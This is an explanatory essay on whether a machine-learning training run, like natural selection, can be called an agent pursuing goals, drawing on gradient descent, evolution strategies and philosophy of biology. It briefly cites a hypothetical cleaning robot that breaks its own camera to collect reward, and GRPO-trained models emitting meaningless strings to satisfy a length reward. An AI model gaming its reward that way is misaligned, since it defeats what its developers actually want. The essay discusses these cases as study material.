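# Is the training process itself an agent that pursues goals?

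## What does the question mean, and what are the parts of a training run?

Training is the procedure that gives a machine-learning system its abilities. To make a chatbot or an image classifier, programmers build a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (its parameters). They then run a program that changes those numbers until the model does well on examples, instead of writing its behaviour line by line. People who work with such programs often describe them as if they wanted things. They say that gradient descent, the most common training method, "wants" a lower loss, or that reinforcement learning "seeks" reward. Biologists have argued for much longer about the same way of speaking about evolution, which is said to "aim" at fitness.

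Some of these phrases are harmless shorthand. Taken literally, though, they mean that the procedure that produces the model is itself an agent with a goal, separate from any goals the model may develop. Whether that is true depends on what happens in a training run, which part of the run "training" refers to, and what something has to do to count as pursuing a goal.

### One step of training

Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, uses the example of telling cats from dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, which the model has to turn into one answer, 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does this. A simple version squares the difference between each answer and the correct one, then adds up the results.

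The step that lowers the loss is easier to follow in a model with a single parameter. Suppose the model predicts the weight of a load by multiplying the number of sacks by its parameter, which stands at 3. For two sacks it predicts 6 kg, and the scales show 10. Half the squared error, a usual form of the loss, is 8. The program now works out the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the parameter changes. Here the gradient is −8, so raising the parameter a little will lower the loss. The update rule is the formula that turns this information into a change of the parameter. In gradient descent it reads

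θ → θ − ε · ∂J/∂θ,

where θ is the parameter, J the loss and ε the learning rate, a small number that the developers choose. With a learning rate of 0.1 the parameter rises to 3.8, the prediction becomes 7.6 kg and the loss falls to 2.88. Then the program does it all again with another example. A large model has billions of parameters, and the program changes them together, but the step is the same.

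Hanada compares the method to finding the lowest point of a landscape in the dark by repeatedly letting a ball roll a little and stopping it. The gradient describes the slope only at the current point, so the loss is sure to fall only if the step is small enough. A learning rate of 0.6 would raise the parameter for the sacks to 7.8 and nearly double the loss. The method may also settle at a low point that is not the lowest. Each step normally uses a small random batch of the data, so even the local slope is only an estimate.

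Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its actions, without a list of correct answers. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the usual terms: the policy is a mapping from states to actions, the environment is the system that the policy's actions affect, and the reward is a single number that indicates how well things are going. For a language model, the environment can be very simple. In *ReSyn*'s (2026) procedure, the training program draws a question, the model generates several candidate answers, and a checking program scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The update then makes the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely.

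This is closer to ordinary training than it sounds. In Hanada's derivation of the simplest such rule, the gradient is the one that would train the model to imitate its own response, weighted by the reward. As the essay *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* explains, the model acts, separate code scores the record, gradient descent alters the parameters, and the altered model acts again without ever having received the reward. Engineers can feed the reward to a model as an input, but common reinforcement learning does not do this.

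### What "training" could refer to

Hanada retells a hypothetical case in which developers reward a cleaning robot whenever it detects no trash, and the robot could collect that reward by breaking its own camera. Suppose it does, and somebody says that training wanted the model to cheat. "Training" could refer to any of five things.

| What "training" names | What the remark then comes to |
|---|---|
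| The update rule alone | The formula makes actions more likely when reward follows them. It has no term for cheating and would reinforce honest sweeping in the same way. |
| The training process: the update rule with the model, data, environment and reward | In this set-up a broken camera scored as well as a clean floor. That much is true. Whether it amounts to wanting is still open. |
| The finished model | The robot itself now aims to cheat. That may be so, or it may have acquired a habit with no aim behind it. |
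| The developers | False. They wanted a clean room. |
| The developers and the training process together | Hard to say. The people wanted a clean room, and the reward they wrote paid for a broken camera. |

Writers on reinforcement learning use the word "agent" for different parts of a training run. *Topological Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses it for whatever learns and makes decisions, which covers both the policy and its update rule. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes no real distinction between an agent and a policy. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent's goal is to choose a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. A fixed policy cannot make that choice because it is one of the options, so this description fits the learning process better than the trained policy.

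Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish between the programmers, the learning algorithm, which they call the base optimizer, and the model it produces. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that we can't say whether a system has agency until we choose its boundary, and that several boundaries are usually defensible. The robot case supports these claims about boundaries, even if one doesn't accept the rest of their argument.

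### Selection and pursuit

One person fills a tray with small stones by shaking a sieve over it. Another fills a tray by looking for small stones along a beach. Nobody could tell from the trays which person had used the sieve.

Selection is a change in what is common that happens because some variants stay, or leave copies, more than others do. Pursuit means changing one's methods to reach a goal, including when circumstances change. The sieve selects stones but doesn't pursue small ones. If the sieve's mesh stretches, it lets large stones through for as long as anyone shakes it. The person on the beach is pursuing small stones, and if they find only large ones, they will try further along, go to a river, or fetch a hammer.

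Selection can do much more than sort when it is combined with copying. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* describes an imaginary trainer who asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from the ones that do and kills the rest. After enough generations, this produces a dog that sits on command, even though no dog was ever given a treat. The essay argues that reinforcement learning is more like this breeding than like teaching one dog with treats.

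But people often use selection to get something they want. The breeder wants a dog that sits, and the person shaking the sieve presumably wants small stones. Hubinger and colleagues make a related point about a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without optimizing for anything. The optimizing was done by the person who searched through possible designs for one that would hold water. So even if a training run selects, something may still be using it to pursue a goal.

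### Five marks of pursuit

The result alone does not separate the two, so a test must cover both what a system does when conditions change and how it arrives at its behavior. Five marks appear often in the literature.

One mark of pursuing a goal is returning to it after a disturbance. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, give the example of a homing torpedo that is drawn off course by the noise of passing whales and turns back towards the ship once they have gone. It can also find the ship from the south or from the west. Lee and McShea call the first ability persistence and the second plasticity. They devised a measure for each and tried them on bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and on a person following a heat gradient. Their measure of persistence is how much more likely than chance a thing is to move towards the goal after a disturbance. This mark is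 easy to test for but also rather easy to pass. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom however one pushes it, and few people would say it has a goal.

It is harder for a system to adapt when the consequences of its actions change. A simple torpedo with crossed rudder cables will steer away from the ship. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares, and the cheese is usually on the right. If the cheese were mostly on the left and the mouse learned this, it would start going left. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

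Under their definition, Kenton and colleagues do not generally count a policy with fixed parameters as an agent, because it will behave as before when its actions begin to have different effects. They do count the training process, because training in the altered environment would produce a different policy. They treat the thermostat the same way. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat does not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. People may do some of this adapting, however. If the environment changes during a training run, the update rule keeps changing the policy without help, but if it changes afterwards, somebody has to notice and start the run again.

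Some writers also require an agent to choose means by looking ahead, because trial and error can produce adaptation without foresight. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) treats the capacity to represent possible courses of action, assess their consequences and select accordingly as central to agency. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) requires planning over several steps, "not just optimization". Behaviour can look planned when it isn't. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes *Portia* spiders, which reach their prey by detours during which they lose sight of it, and which seem to scan the ground before setting out. Experiments found no planning. The spider follows a moment-by-moment rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of vision, and the rule happens to produce the most direct route. The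 question for a training run is whether the choice of one step depends on where later steps would lead.

Another possible mark of a goal-directed process is an inner state that represents the goal and helps cause the behaviour. Okasha thinks this is the most promising feature that such processes have in common. The best argument for it is that animals and people can pursue things that don't exist. A salmon may head for a stream that has dried up, and people have searched for the Holy Grail. A missing object can't send out a signal to steer the seeker, so something inside the seeker must do the steering. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally for whatever scores high on an objective explicitly represented within it, and they count learning algorithms as optimizers on that ground. The training code contains the loss as a formula, so it seems to represent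 a goal. But the rest of the program may use only the formula's slope, and it is arguable whether a slope represents a goal.

The last mark of an agent is having one goal rather than several in conflict. A review of a book by Okasha in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports the view that an organism must have "unity of purpose" for it to be useful to treat it as an agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which deals with legal liability, defines agents as entities or collections of entities that act to bring about relatively coherent goals. That definition could include developers together with their training process. However, it is not always obvious how to count goals. Hanada explains that when developers tune a chatbot on human preferences, they add to the reward a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model. On paper, these are two conflicting aims, but the program adds them into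 one number.

Philosophers disagree about what agency requires. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard theory, an action is intentional when the right mental states, such as desires, beliefs and intentions, cause it in the right way. Donald Davidson, whose work the theory rests on, thought that only creatures with language have such states. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that starting from human intentional action makes simpler forms of agency hard to account for. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, whose proposal the encyclopedia also discusses, credit bacteria with a minimal agency that needs no representation of goals, but they require an agent to maintain itself by metabolism, which excludes artificial systems. Daniel Dennett holds that we should ascribe mental states and agency to a system when doing so successfully predicts what it does.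 Okasha takes seriously the possibility that goal-directedness is not a single thing in nature, and that observers project it onto processes that merely look purposeful.

Lee and McShea postpone the search for necessary and sufficient conditions for goal-directedness. They conclude from their measurements that it comes in degrees and seems to have partly independent components. If so, a training process can have some of these components and lack others. Even people who want a yes-or-no answer may disagree while accepting the same facts about training. For example, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but a follower of Davidson could accept everything they say about how it adapts and still deny that it is one.

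## Does natural selection aim at anything?

Natural selection is a good first case because its products look as if someone made them for a purpose. In 1802 the theologian William Paley argued that anyone who found a watch on a heath would infer a watchmaker, and that the eye is as good evidence of a maker as a telescope is. Dawkins, in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), agrees that the eye needs a special explanation but rejects Paley's. A watchmaker designs cogs and springs for a future use, whereas natural selection involves no foresight. Heritable variants arise by chance, some leave more offspring than others under current conditions, and the next generation starts from there. An eye can evolve this way if each stage is of some use by itself. Even a very poor eye, for example, may show an animal which direction a predator is coming from.

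Many people doubt that natural selection could build complex things without aiming at them, because the odds seem hopeless. One of the four chains in a haemoglobin molecule has 146 links, each of which could be any of 20 amino acids, so there are about 10¹⁹⁰ possible chains. Dawkins agrees that a single round of sorting, like passing stones through a sieve once, could never find the right one. But in what he calls cumulative selection, the survivors of one round are copied with small errors, and the copies go through the next round.

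### The weasel program

To show how much difference this makes, Dawkins wrote a program to produce a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. The line has 28 characters, each of which can be any of 26 letters or a space, so the chance of typing it at random in one try is 1 in 27²⁸, or about 1 in 10⁴⁰. Dawkins estimated that his computer would need around 10³⁰ years to produce it by random guessing.

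The cumulative version also starts with 28 random characters. The program copies them repeatedly with occasional errors, keeps the copy most like the target, and repeats the process with that copy. In Dawkins's first run, the phrase was METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL by generation 30 and matched the target in generation 43. Two more runs took 64 and 41 generations.

Cumulative selection is so much faster because the waiting times for the letters no longer multiply. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, calculates this for a simpler version with 23 letters and no spaces, in which correct letters stay locked. At one guess per second, random guessing would take about 10²⁵ years. With locking, each letter takes 26 guesses on average. If the letters must be found in a fixed order, the total is about 23 × 26 = 598 seconds, or ten minutes. If they can be found in any order, Arthur's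 formula gives about a minute and a half. This version has a single string and no breeding, so the speedup doesn't require a population.

An improbable result is therefore poor evidence of foresight. But the program can't show that evolution has no goal, because the program itself has one, in the sense that it compares every phrase with a target. Dawkins says the example is misleading in this respect, because evolution has no distant target. In each generation, only survival or, more generally, reproduction matters. If a lineage seems in hindsight to have progressed towards something, that is a by-product of many short-term steps. Arthur likewise denies that evolution searches for a specific target. The phrase stands in for something complicated, such as an eye, and the model is meant to show how long such a thing might take to evolve.

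A training run with a written loss is more like Dawkins's weasel program than like evolution. *How Information Evolves* (2026) describes the program as "effectively implementing supervised optimization", which is also how developers train a model to tell cats from dogs. They write down the loss before the run, as Dawkins wrote down the target phrase, and it stays the same while the model changes. But unlike Dawkins, who put the finished phrase in his program, the developers have no list of the right parameters. They have only the right answers for their training pictures, and many different parameter settings may do equally well.

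Having a target doesn't give the weasel program foresight either. In each generation it just keeps the copy closest to the target. A word puzzle that Arthur uses shows what foresight would add. The player turns HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time, and every step has to be a word, just as every ancestor of a living animal had to be viable. One solution is HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL. A program that accepted only words with more letters in the right place would stop at TEAL, because neither TAAL nor TEIL is an everyday word. A person who can see the later steps will change TEAL to TELL, which is no closer to TAIL, in order to reach TALL. Natural selection can't favor TELL because it leads to TALL. A population might still get past TEAL if TELL happened to spread by chance, which biologists call drift.

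The weasel program has one of the marks of pursuing a goal. If somebody scrambled ten letters in generation 30, it would restore them, a property Lee and McShea call persistence. But Dawkins was the one who wanted the line from *Hamlet*, and the program would have produced 28 characters of gibberish just as readily if he had typed them in. In nature nobody types in a phrase, so it is less clear what selection could be returning to.

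### Two things that might be the agent

Samir Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) distinguishes two things biologists may be doing when they talk about goals in evolution. The first is treating an evolved organism as an agent. Wilson's review of the book mentions its example of a cactus, which we can describe as having the goal of survival and growing spines to achieve it. Elsewhere, Okasha gives the example of female rats that kill their malformed young. Biologists may say that the rats know these offspring won't survive and don't want to waste resources on them.

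Or they may be treating natural selection itself as an agent, as when they say that "Mother Nature", a favourite phrase of Daniel Dennett's, picked the best design. Darwin wrote that natural selection was "daily and hourly scrutinising" every variation, though he was uneasy about comparing it to an agent. He later adopted the phrase "survival of the fittest", which doesn't suggest that anyone is choosing. The remark that training wanted the cleaning robot to cheat is ambiguous in the same way.

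Okasha thinks there is often good reason to treat organisms as agents. Many act in goal-directed ways, adjust their behavior to their surroundings, and have traits that evolved because they helped their bearers. None of this requires an organism to have thoughts. He finds it much harder to defend treating natural selection as an agent. Doing so compares selection to a rational person who ranks the options and takes the best, and the comparison only works if the ranking stays the same for long enough. The ranking can change when, for example, the climate warms and a thick coat becomes a burden instead of an advantage.

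Selection can also change the ranking by itself. Arthur retells the standard explanation of why many species have about as many males as females. When males are rare, a son has better mating prospects than a daughter, so parents who produce more sons have more grandchildren. Males then become more common, and the advantage disappears. Whether it is better to have sons or daughters therefore depends on what the rest of the population has been having, which biologists call frequency dependence.

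Even when the ranking is fixed, inheritance may prevent a population from settling on the best option. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have some protection against malaria, while two copies cause a serious disease. Where malaria is common, having exactly one copy is best. But when both parents have one copy, on average only half of their children do too. The rest have none or two, so selection can't permanently eliminate either group.

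Okasha requires an organism to have unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal, the organism's fitness. Some flowering plants lack this unity in one respect. Genes in their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy, stop them from making pollen. Plants usually inherit mitochondria only through the seed parent, so the loss of pollen doesn't keep these genes from being passed on, and they spread if the plant makes more seeds instead. Okasha says that this male sterility can't be a goal of the plant, though we can think of it as a goal of the genes.

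Wilson doubts that this condition can settle as much as Okasha wants. People have conflicting purposes too, and we still call them agents. If unity comes in degrees, a plant could still be an agent despite its sterile flowers, as a person is despite a bad habit. This seems a fair objection to a strict rule about organisms, but it doesn't support the claim that selection itself is an agent. Selection can spread the genes that stop pollen production, and also genes in the same plant's cell nuclei that restore it. It is hard to name a purpose that both changes serve, other than making each gene more common.

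Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees that treating selection as an agent is probably more harmful than useful, although he notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended it. Philosophers also disagree about whether talk of agents does any harm in evolutionary biology. Veit recounts in *Agential thinking* (2021) that Peter Godfrey-Smith called such talk "something of a trap", and Dennett replied that he had expected a parade of bad examples and found none. A possible bad example is the belief that selection always makes a population fitter.

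### Does selection maximize fitness?

In 1930, the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. According to the theorem, the rate at which selection directly raises average fitness equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, a measure of how much individuals differ in fitness because of genes whose effects add up. For a population with separate generations, the rate is this variance divided by the average fitness. A variance can't be negative, so the direct effect of selection can't lower average fitness.

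Suppose half the individuals in a population have one offspring each, the other half have two, and all offspring are like their parents. Average fitness is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the theorem gives a rise of 0.25 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.17. In the next generation, the more fertile type makes up two thirds of the population and average fitness is 1.67. The average then keeps rising towards 2. Someone who looked only at cases like this could reasonably conclude that selection maximizes fitness.

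But the theorem covers only part of the change in fitness. Fisher attributed the rest to changes in the environment, and an individual's environment includes the other members of its population. A game called the prisoner's dilemma shows how much they matter. Suppose animals meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each, and two defectors have 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 5 offspring and the cooperator has none. Offspring behave as their parents did.

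If x is the share of cooperators, a cooperator gets 3x points on average. A defector gets 5x + (1 − x), which comes to 1 + 4x. Defectors are therefore ahead by 1 + x whatever the mixture. The average over the whole population is

x · 3x + (1 − x)(1 + 4x) = 1 + 3x − x².

With 90% cooperators, the average payoff is 2.89. To find each type's share of the next generation, we multiply its current share by its payoff and divide by the average. This is one form of the replicator equation, in which a variant's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average.

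| Generation | Cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.26 | 4.01 | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48% | 1.44 | 2.92 | 2.21 |
| 6 | 16% | 0.48 | 1.64 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

Defectors do better than cooperators in every generation, yet the population's average fitness falls towards 1 without any outside interference with selection. This decline is the opposite of what happens in a picture biologists often use, from the geneticist Sewall Wright, in which an evolving population climbs a hill whose height is its average fitness.

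Fisher's theorem still holds here. In the first generation, cooperators fall from 90% to 84% of the population. If the two payoffs had stayed at 2.70 and 4.60, this shift alone would have raised the average from 2.89 to 3.00, and the rise of 0.11 is the variance divided by the average, just as the theorem requires. But with fewer cooperators to meet, everybody gets less. The payoffs drop to 2.52 and 4.36, and the real average is 2.82. (The Price equation, an identity that applies to the average of any trait, splits a change in a similar way.)

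Okasha argues that we often cannot separate selection's effect on fitness from the environment's, which is his objection to the possible reply that selection was pushing fitness up while a worsening environment pushed it down. Here the environment got worse because selection made cooperators rarer. He thinks that theorems like Fisher's show at most how selection could produce well-adapted organisms in a constant environment, and that biologists need evidence from the organisms themselves to find out whether it did.

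Ordinary training on a fixed set of pictures is closer to the constant environment, because a model's loss doesn't depend on what other models do. But when a policy learns by playing against copies of itself, its opponents change as it does, so a series of improvements against the current opponent may not add up to overall improvement.

Natural selection does not always move populations towards higher average fitness, so "selection aims at fitness" is false as a general claim if that is what it means. It is true if it means only that variants with more offspring become more common. But that describes what happens at each step, and such steps could continue forever without the process trying to reach any particular state.

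### The reply from the maximizing side

People who think natural selection maximizes something can accept every number in the table. The most ambitious attempt to justify that view is the biologist Alan Grafen's Formal Darwinism project, which treats the individual organism as the maximizer. Grafen aims to prove that where selection operates as population genetics describes, organisms will tend to behave as if each were maximizing its own fitness. The prisoner's dilemma fits this fairly well. A defector in the starting population gets 4.6 points and would get only 2.7 by cooperating. When everyone defects, a lone cooperator would get nothing. Players who each did the best they could for themselves would therefore all end up defecting too, and none of them would have been trying to raise the average.

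Grafen's approach can also explain why animals sometimes cooperate, because it uses inclusive fitness, which takes account of an animal's effects on the reproduction of its relatives. Suppose that cooperators meet only cooperators and defectors meet only defectors, as might happen if the animals lived among their own clones. Cooperators then get 3 points and defectors get 1, so cooperation spreads and the average rises from 2.8 to 3. An animal that valued its clone's offspring as highly as its own would cooperate, so the organism can still be described as a maximizer. Selection is harder to describe that way, because with the same payoffs and the same rule of copying, it raises the average in one case and lowers it in the other, depending only on who meets whom.

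The biologist Andy Gardner goes further than Grafen's mathematics requires. According to Veit, Gardner takes Fisher's theorem to show that the individual organism is the agent and that maximizing its fitness is its agenda. Okasha replied that Gardner had read his own agenda into Fisher. The theorem describes one component of the change in a population's average fitness, and it takes considerable further argument to reach a conclusion about what an individual is trying to do.

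Okasha also points out that Grafen's proofs need assumptions that often fail. One is that the effects of different individuals' actions on fitness add up. They don't in the game above, where an animal scores 2 points less by cooperating than by defecting if the other animal cooperates, and 1 point less if it defects. Defecting scores higher either way, so the failure does no damage here, but it may when the better choice depends on what others do.

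Gardner (2019) also gives a more practical defence of treating organisms as agents. People are good at solving problems about agents with goals, and logical puzzles that most people get wrong become easy when restated that way. He argues that biologists who can think of organisms as agents are therefore more likely to notice interesting patterns than those who must think only in terms of gene frequencies. That is a good reason to use the idea, but not to think that the organism literally has the goal, and still less that selection does.

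Even the claim about organisms needs some care. Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* quotes the psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who wrote in 1992 that organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Their reason was that selection can't tailor an individual's behaviour to the particular situation it faces. For example, a small bird will go on feeding a cuckoo chick that has thrown the bird's own young out of the nest. The bird gains nothing, but feeding whatever begs in the nest usually helped its ancestors raise their own young. The population may eventually change if some birds happen to be born with a tendency to throw out cuckoo eggs and they raise more young than the others. Selection can't favour that tendency until it appears in some birds, however many cuckoos the population raises.

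## Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Gradient descent uses the loss to compute which change would help and then makes that change, whereas natural selection depends on useful changes arising by chance. Yet people often class the two together. The essay *Optimisation* divides processes into selective and predictive, and it lists gradient descent on Atari games as selective, alongside bacteria that develop antibiotic resistance. Its predictive examples include a hacker looking for a way into a secure system. If this classification is right, the case against treating natural selection as an agent may also apply to training. Otherwise, anyone who denies that training has goals needs a different argument.

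### Blind variation and selective retention

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thinking works by what he called blind variation and selective retention. People produce ideas without knowing which ones will work, and keep those that do. Gary Cziko's *Universal Selection Theory* quotes Campbell's broader claim that this process is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". If he was right, gradient descent should be an example too, since a model trained with it can learn to tell cats from dogs.

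The answer depends largely on what "blind" means. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, points out that Campbell never required the variations to be random. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, recommends the biologists' meaning, which is that variation is undirected. Some mutations are more common than others, and ultraviolet light makes mutations more frequent, but a mutation for thick fur doesn't become more likely because thick fur would be useful. Campbell later preferred "unjustified", meaning that nobody knows in advance whether a variation is good. A mechanic who checks the most likely fault first is making directed guesses, but they are still unjustified in Campbell's sense because any of them may be wrong.

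Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001), in *A general account of selection*, looked for a definition of selection that would cover evolution, the immune system and learning from rewards without covering everything. In their account, selection consists of replication, variation and interaction with an environment. Copies differ slightly, the environment affects how well each one does, and the more successful ones leave more copies in the next round. They call evolution, the immune system and learning from rewards "incredibly wasteful and inefficient", and think this is the main reason these processes can produce anything new and complex.

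Gradient descent doesn't look like selection, because it changes a single model, makes no copies of it to compare, and calculates each change from the slope of the loss.

### The same problem solved three ways

A model with one parameter, w, and the loss (w − 3)² has its lowest loss at w = 3. If w starts at 0, the loss is 9 and the slope is −6. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent moves w to 0.6, where the loss is 5.76.

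A mutate-and-keep rule compares losses instead of using the slope. If it tries −0.5 and 0.5, which have losses of 12.25 and 6.25, it discards −0.5 and starts again from 0.5.

An evolution strategy is a method that also makes random tries but combines their results. In this case it can subtract one loss from the other and divide by the distance between the tries:

(6.25 − 12.25) ÷ 1 = −6.

This is exactly the slope, so the program can take the same step to 0.6 as gradient descent, without any calculus. The worse try contributed as much to the estimate as the better one. The match is exact because the loss is a simple square. If the loss were (w − 3)⁴, the true slope would be −108 and the same two tries would give −111. Tries closer together, at −0.1 and 0.1, would give −108.12.

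With more parameters, one pair of tries isn't enough. Suppose the loss is (w − 3)² + (v − 1)² and both parameters start at 0, where the slopes are −6 for w and −2 for v. The program moves both parameters at once, each up or down by half a unit, then tries the opposite move. It assigns the difference in loss to each parameter, reversing the sign for any parameter that went down in the first try.

| Pair of tries | Losses | Difference | Estimated slopes for w and v |
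|---|---|---|---|
| Both up; both down | 6.5; 14.5 | −8 | −8 and −8 |
| w up and v down; w down and v up | 8.5; 12.5 | −4 | −4 and +4 |
| Average of the two pairs | | | −6 and −2 |

Neither pair gives the right slopes, and the second has the wrong sign for v, but their average is exactly right. So averaging blind tries can recover the gradient. If the directions are chosen at random, though, the average approaches the gradient only gradually, and a model with a billion parameters has far more directions than anyone could try. Backpropagation, the usual way to calculate gradients, finds the slopes for all the parameters in one forward and one backward pass through the model.

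### When keeping the better copy amounts to gradient descent

An evolution strategy still does arithmetic with the losses, but Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that a program can get a similar result just by keeping some changes and rejecting others. Their procedure adds a small random number to every parameter of a network, recalculates the loss, and either keeps or undoes the change. In the strictest version, it keeps a change only if the loss doesn't rise.

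In the one-parameter example, that means that small upward changes survive and downward ones don't. If σ is the standard deviation of the random changes, w rises by σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, per try on average. With many parameters, the average change is

−(σ/√(2π)) · ∇U/|∇U|,

where U is the loss, ∇U is the list of its slopes and |∇U| is their overall size. This is the direction gradient descent takes, but the length of the step no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

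The dependence on steepness returns if the program sometimes keeps a harmful change. Suppose that a change that raises the loss by ΔU survives with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the program is. Wrong moves then do more damage on a steep slope, so the program rejects more of them. The average change becomes

−(βσ²/2) · ∇U,

which is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

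These formulas describe averages, and individual runs fluctuate around them. Whitelam and colleagues checked them on a network with 7,489 parameters learning to reproduce a sine curve. They averaged the parameters from 100 mutate-and-keep runs and got essentially the same network as gradient descent. The match depends on small mutations. With larger ones the network may still learn, but by a different path, and if they are too large it won't learn in any practical amount of time. The result also doesn't cover more elaborate evolutionary methods, such as those in which networks in a population affect one another.

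The proof weakens one objection to calling gradient descent a form of selection, which is that selection needs a population and gradient descent has only one model. The mutate-and-keep rule also has only one model, apart from the altered copy it is testing. But the proof is about the path the parameters take, not the method that produces it, so it doesn't show that gradient descent is a form of selection.

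A learning rate that is too high shows the difference. At 1.1, gradient descent would move w from 0 to 6.6, raising the loss from 9 to 12.96. The strict mutate-and-keep rule would return w to 0, but gradient descent continues from 6.6 because its update rule has no step for rejecting a change.

The proof is more useful as a warning against inferring that something is steering a model because its loss falls along the steepest path. Blind changes and a filter would, on average, produce the same path.

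### Evolution strategies on language models

For years, few researchers expected random changes to work on models with billions of parameters. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used them to fine-tune language models, that is, to give models that had already been trained some further training for a particular task. In each round, their program makes 30 altered versions of the model by adding random noise to every parameter, and scores each version's answers. The update is

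θ → θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zₙεₙ,

where θ stands for the parameters, α is the learning rate, N is the number of versions, εₙ is the noise in version n, and Zₙ measures how far that version's reward was above or below the average. A version that did badly pushes the parameters in the opposite direction from its own noise. The program then discards all 30 versions and continues with a blend that it has never tested. Despite its name, then, the method is closer to the slope estimate above than to breeding from the best dog.

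Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement-learning methods that calculate gradients from the rewards for sampled answers. The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Across seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36 percentage points on average, PPO by 18 and GRPO by 21. Evolution strategies raised the accuracy of the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, from 0.1% to 14.4%, while the gradient-based methods never got it above 0.5%. On another small model, the gap was only about two points. In most cases, evolution strategies matched the other methods' accuracy with less than a fifth as many trials.

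The methods also increased reward in different ways. In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for giving answers close in length to the shortest correct one, such as "Red" when asked for a primary colour. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless the reward included a large enough penalty for drifting away from the original model. Evolution strategies never produced such strings, even without a penalty. At about the same reward, the outputs of models trained with evolution strategies had drifted roughly half as far from the original model's as those of models trained with GRPO, by the usual measure, and results varied much less from run to run.

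Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because evolution strategies improve the average score of many slightly different models, and a trick that works only with very precise parameter values will fail in most of them. Similarly, the widely spaced tries gave −111 instead of −108 because they measured the loss over a region rather than at a single point.

The experiments don't compare selection with gradient descent in general, either. PPO and GRPO also rely on random trials, but they vary the words in the answers rather than the parameters, so much of the difference could come from where the randomness is added.

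### Does anything compete inside the model?

A reader of *Optimisation* objected in the comments that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection and no real competition. Another commenter suggested that the candidates are all the small steps gradient descent could take from the current point, and that the slope determines which one it takes. This seems too broad a use of "selection". Someone who solves 2x = 6 by dividing hasn't selected 3 from among all the numbers, even though every other number was a possible answer. Gradient descent likewise calculates one step without trying the others.

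Looking for the candidates inside the model is more promising. One proposal, made in a comment, is that gradient descent strengthens useful circuits that the random starting values already happen to contain.

A small example shows how this could work. Suppose the right answer is 1 and a model adds the outputs of two strands. Each strand multiplies its input by two parameters, and all four parameters start at 0.1. Strand A's input is 1 and strand B's is 0.5, so A contributes 0.01 and B contributes 0.005. The slope for each parameter depends on the size of the other parameter in its strand, so the parameters grow by a percentage at each step, and A's percentage is twice B's. With small steps, A's share of the output rises from two thirds to about 95% by the time the answer is right. B then stops growing because no error is left. If both of B's parameters had started at zero, B would never have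 grown.

This is a lot like selection. The more useful strand gains a larger share, the strands compete to correct the same error, and a strand that isn't there can't spread. The replicator equation works similarly. While payoffs stay fixed, it is a kind of gradient ascent on the average payoff, with each variant's step scaled by its share.

However, gradient descent doesn't always need something to amplify. In the model with one parameter, w started at zero and gradient descent moved it straight to 0.6.

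The comment about circuits cites the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that could learn the task about as well by itself from the same starting values. This supports the comment only partly, because the small network still has to learn and so isn't a finished circuit that training merely keeps. Another commenter replied that, as far as they knew, the whole suggestion was false.

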